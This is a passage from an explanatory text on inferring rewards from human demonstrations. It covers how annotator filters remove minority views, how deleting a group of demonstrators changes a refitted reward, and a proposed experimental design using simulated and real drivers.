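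The researchers tried three common filters, which score people by an estimate of their competence or by their agreement with others. In the survey, 81 per cent of people weren't spammers, so removing nobody classified 81 per cent correctly, and no filter was more accurate than that. On the harmful-language data, two filters did slightly better than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of people. Beyond about 5 per cent, removing more people generally moved the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators.

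The filters failed partly because they treated variation as a sign of spam. Most spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A person who always chooses the most popular answer agrees with others more often than a thoughtful person with a minority opinion does.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that high agreement scores often come from removing people who disagree. In the commuter example, two randomly chosen trips use the same road with probability 0.42² + 0.58² ≈ 0.51. After the analyst deletes the motorway minority, the probability rises to 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, although none of the remaining commuters has become more consistent.

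### How to test removal directly

A direct experiment would use simulated demonstrators, because their true rewards are known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used this approach to study rewards inferred from biased behaviour. It measured how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it followed the inferred reward, and how well the method predicted a demonstrator's actions after the walls in a simulated world had moved. A test of removal could adapt both measures:

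1. Create groups of demonstrators with known reward weights, and record their choices in one environment.
2. Fit a reward to everyone's choices.
3. Delete one group and refit from scratch, with the same features, temperature and penalty.
4. Use both rewards to predict new choices that separate the features, and compare the predictions with what the remaining group would really choose.
5. Repeat the refit with new data and different starting weights, and delete random sets of people for comparison.

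The new choices in step 4 matter because a wrong reward can predict the old choices perfectly, as it did for the southerners whose only river road was also quiet. The fraction of the original error that remains after deletion is

(prediction after deletion − true share)/(prediction before deletion − true share)

For the southerners' choice between a busy river road and an ordinary one, the predicted share for the river road fell from 80 per cent to 66.7 per cent after the deletion. The true share was 50 per cent, so the fraction of the error that remained was (66.7 − 50)/(80 − 50) ≈ 0.56. This fraction would be 0 if the refitted model described the remaining people correctly, and 1 if the deletion had changed nothing.

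This measure shows whether a residual is a mistake or a preference that the remaining people share. In the earlier example of five groups who liked quiet roads to different degrees, deleting the keenest group left most of the pooled weight in place, but the refitted model predicted the remaining people's choices correctly, so the remaining error was zero. An experiment should report both the remaining weight and the remaining error, since an accurate residual can still be unwanted.

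Repeated refits provide a noise floor, as in Li and colleagues' study, but they have to vary the starting weights as well as the sample. Suppose the southerners record 1,000 trips and the loop always starts from zero. Refits on new samples would mostly give river weights between 0.61 and 0.77, close to one another even though the southerners' true weight is 0. If the starting weights were instead random, with a standard deviation of 1 and no penalty in the fit, the inferred river weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which would show that the data doesn't determine the weight.

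Random deletions show whether the group's effect is larger than that of having less data. With 500 commuters who record three trips each, deleting a random 100 typically changes the pooled motorway weight by about 0.03, while deleting the 100 members of the motorway minority changes it by about 0.52. If the researcher made 19 random deletions and deleting the minority had a larger effect than any of them, the rank test would give p = 0.05.

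The researcher could then vary one cause of residual preference at a time. The remaining people could share some of the removed preference, or they could take the same roads for another reason, such as a bakery that is missing from the model's data. The removed group could also be drivers whom the remaining cyclists avoid, so the cyclists' routes would still reflect where the drivers went. To test the effect of not knowing who belongs to the group, the researcher could delete people based on a few of their trips instead of their true membership. The same simulations could compare refitting the model to the remaining people's trips with dropping one reward from a model that has several.

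Simulated people follow the choice rule the researcher gives them, so a second experiment should use real people. Researchers could ask volunteers to drive in a simulator and pay some for time saved and others for time spent beside the river. The payments would make the main goals known while leaving the volunteers' mistakes and habits natural. Some volunteers would still follow their own tastes, so researchers would first need to check how strongly the payments affected their choices. They could then remove one paid group's data, refit the reward, and test its predictions on a map where the fast roads no longer run beside the river.
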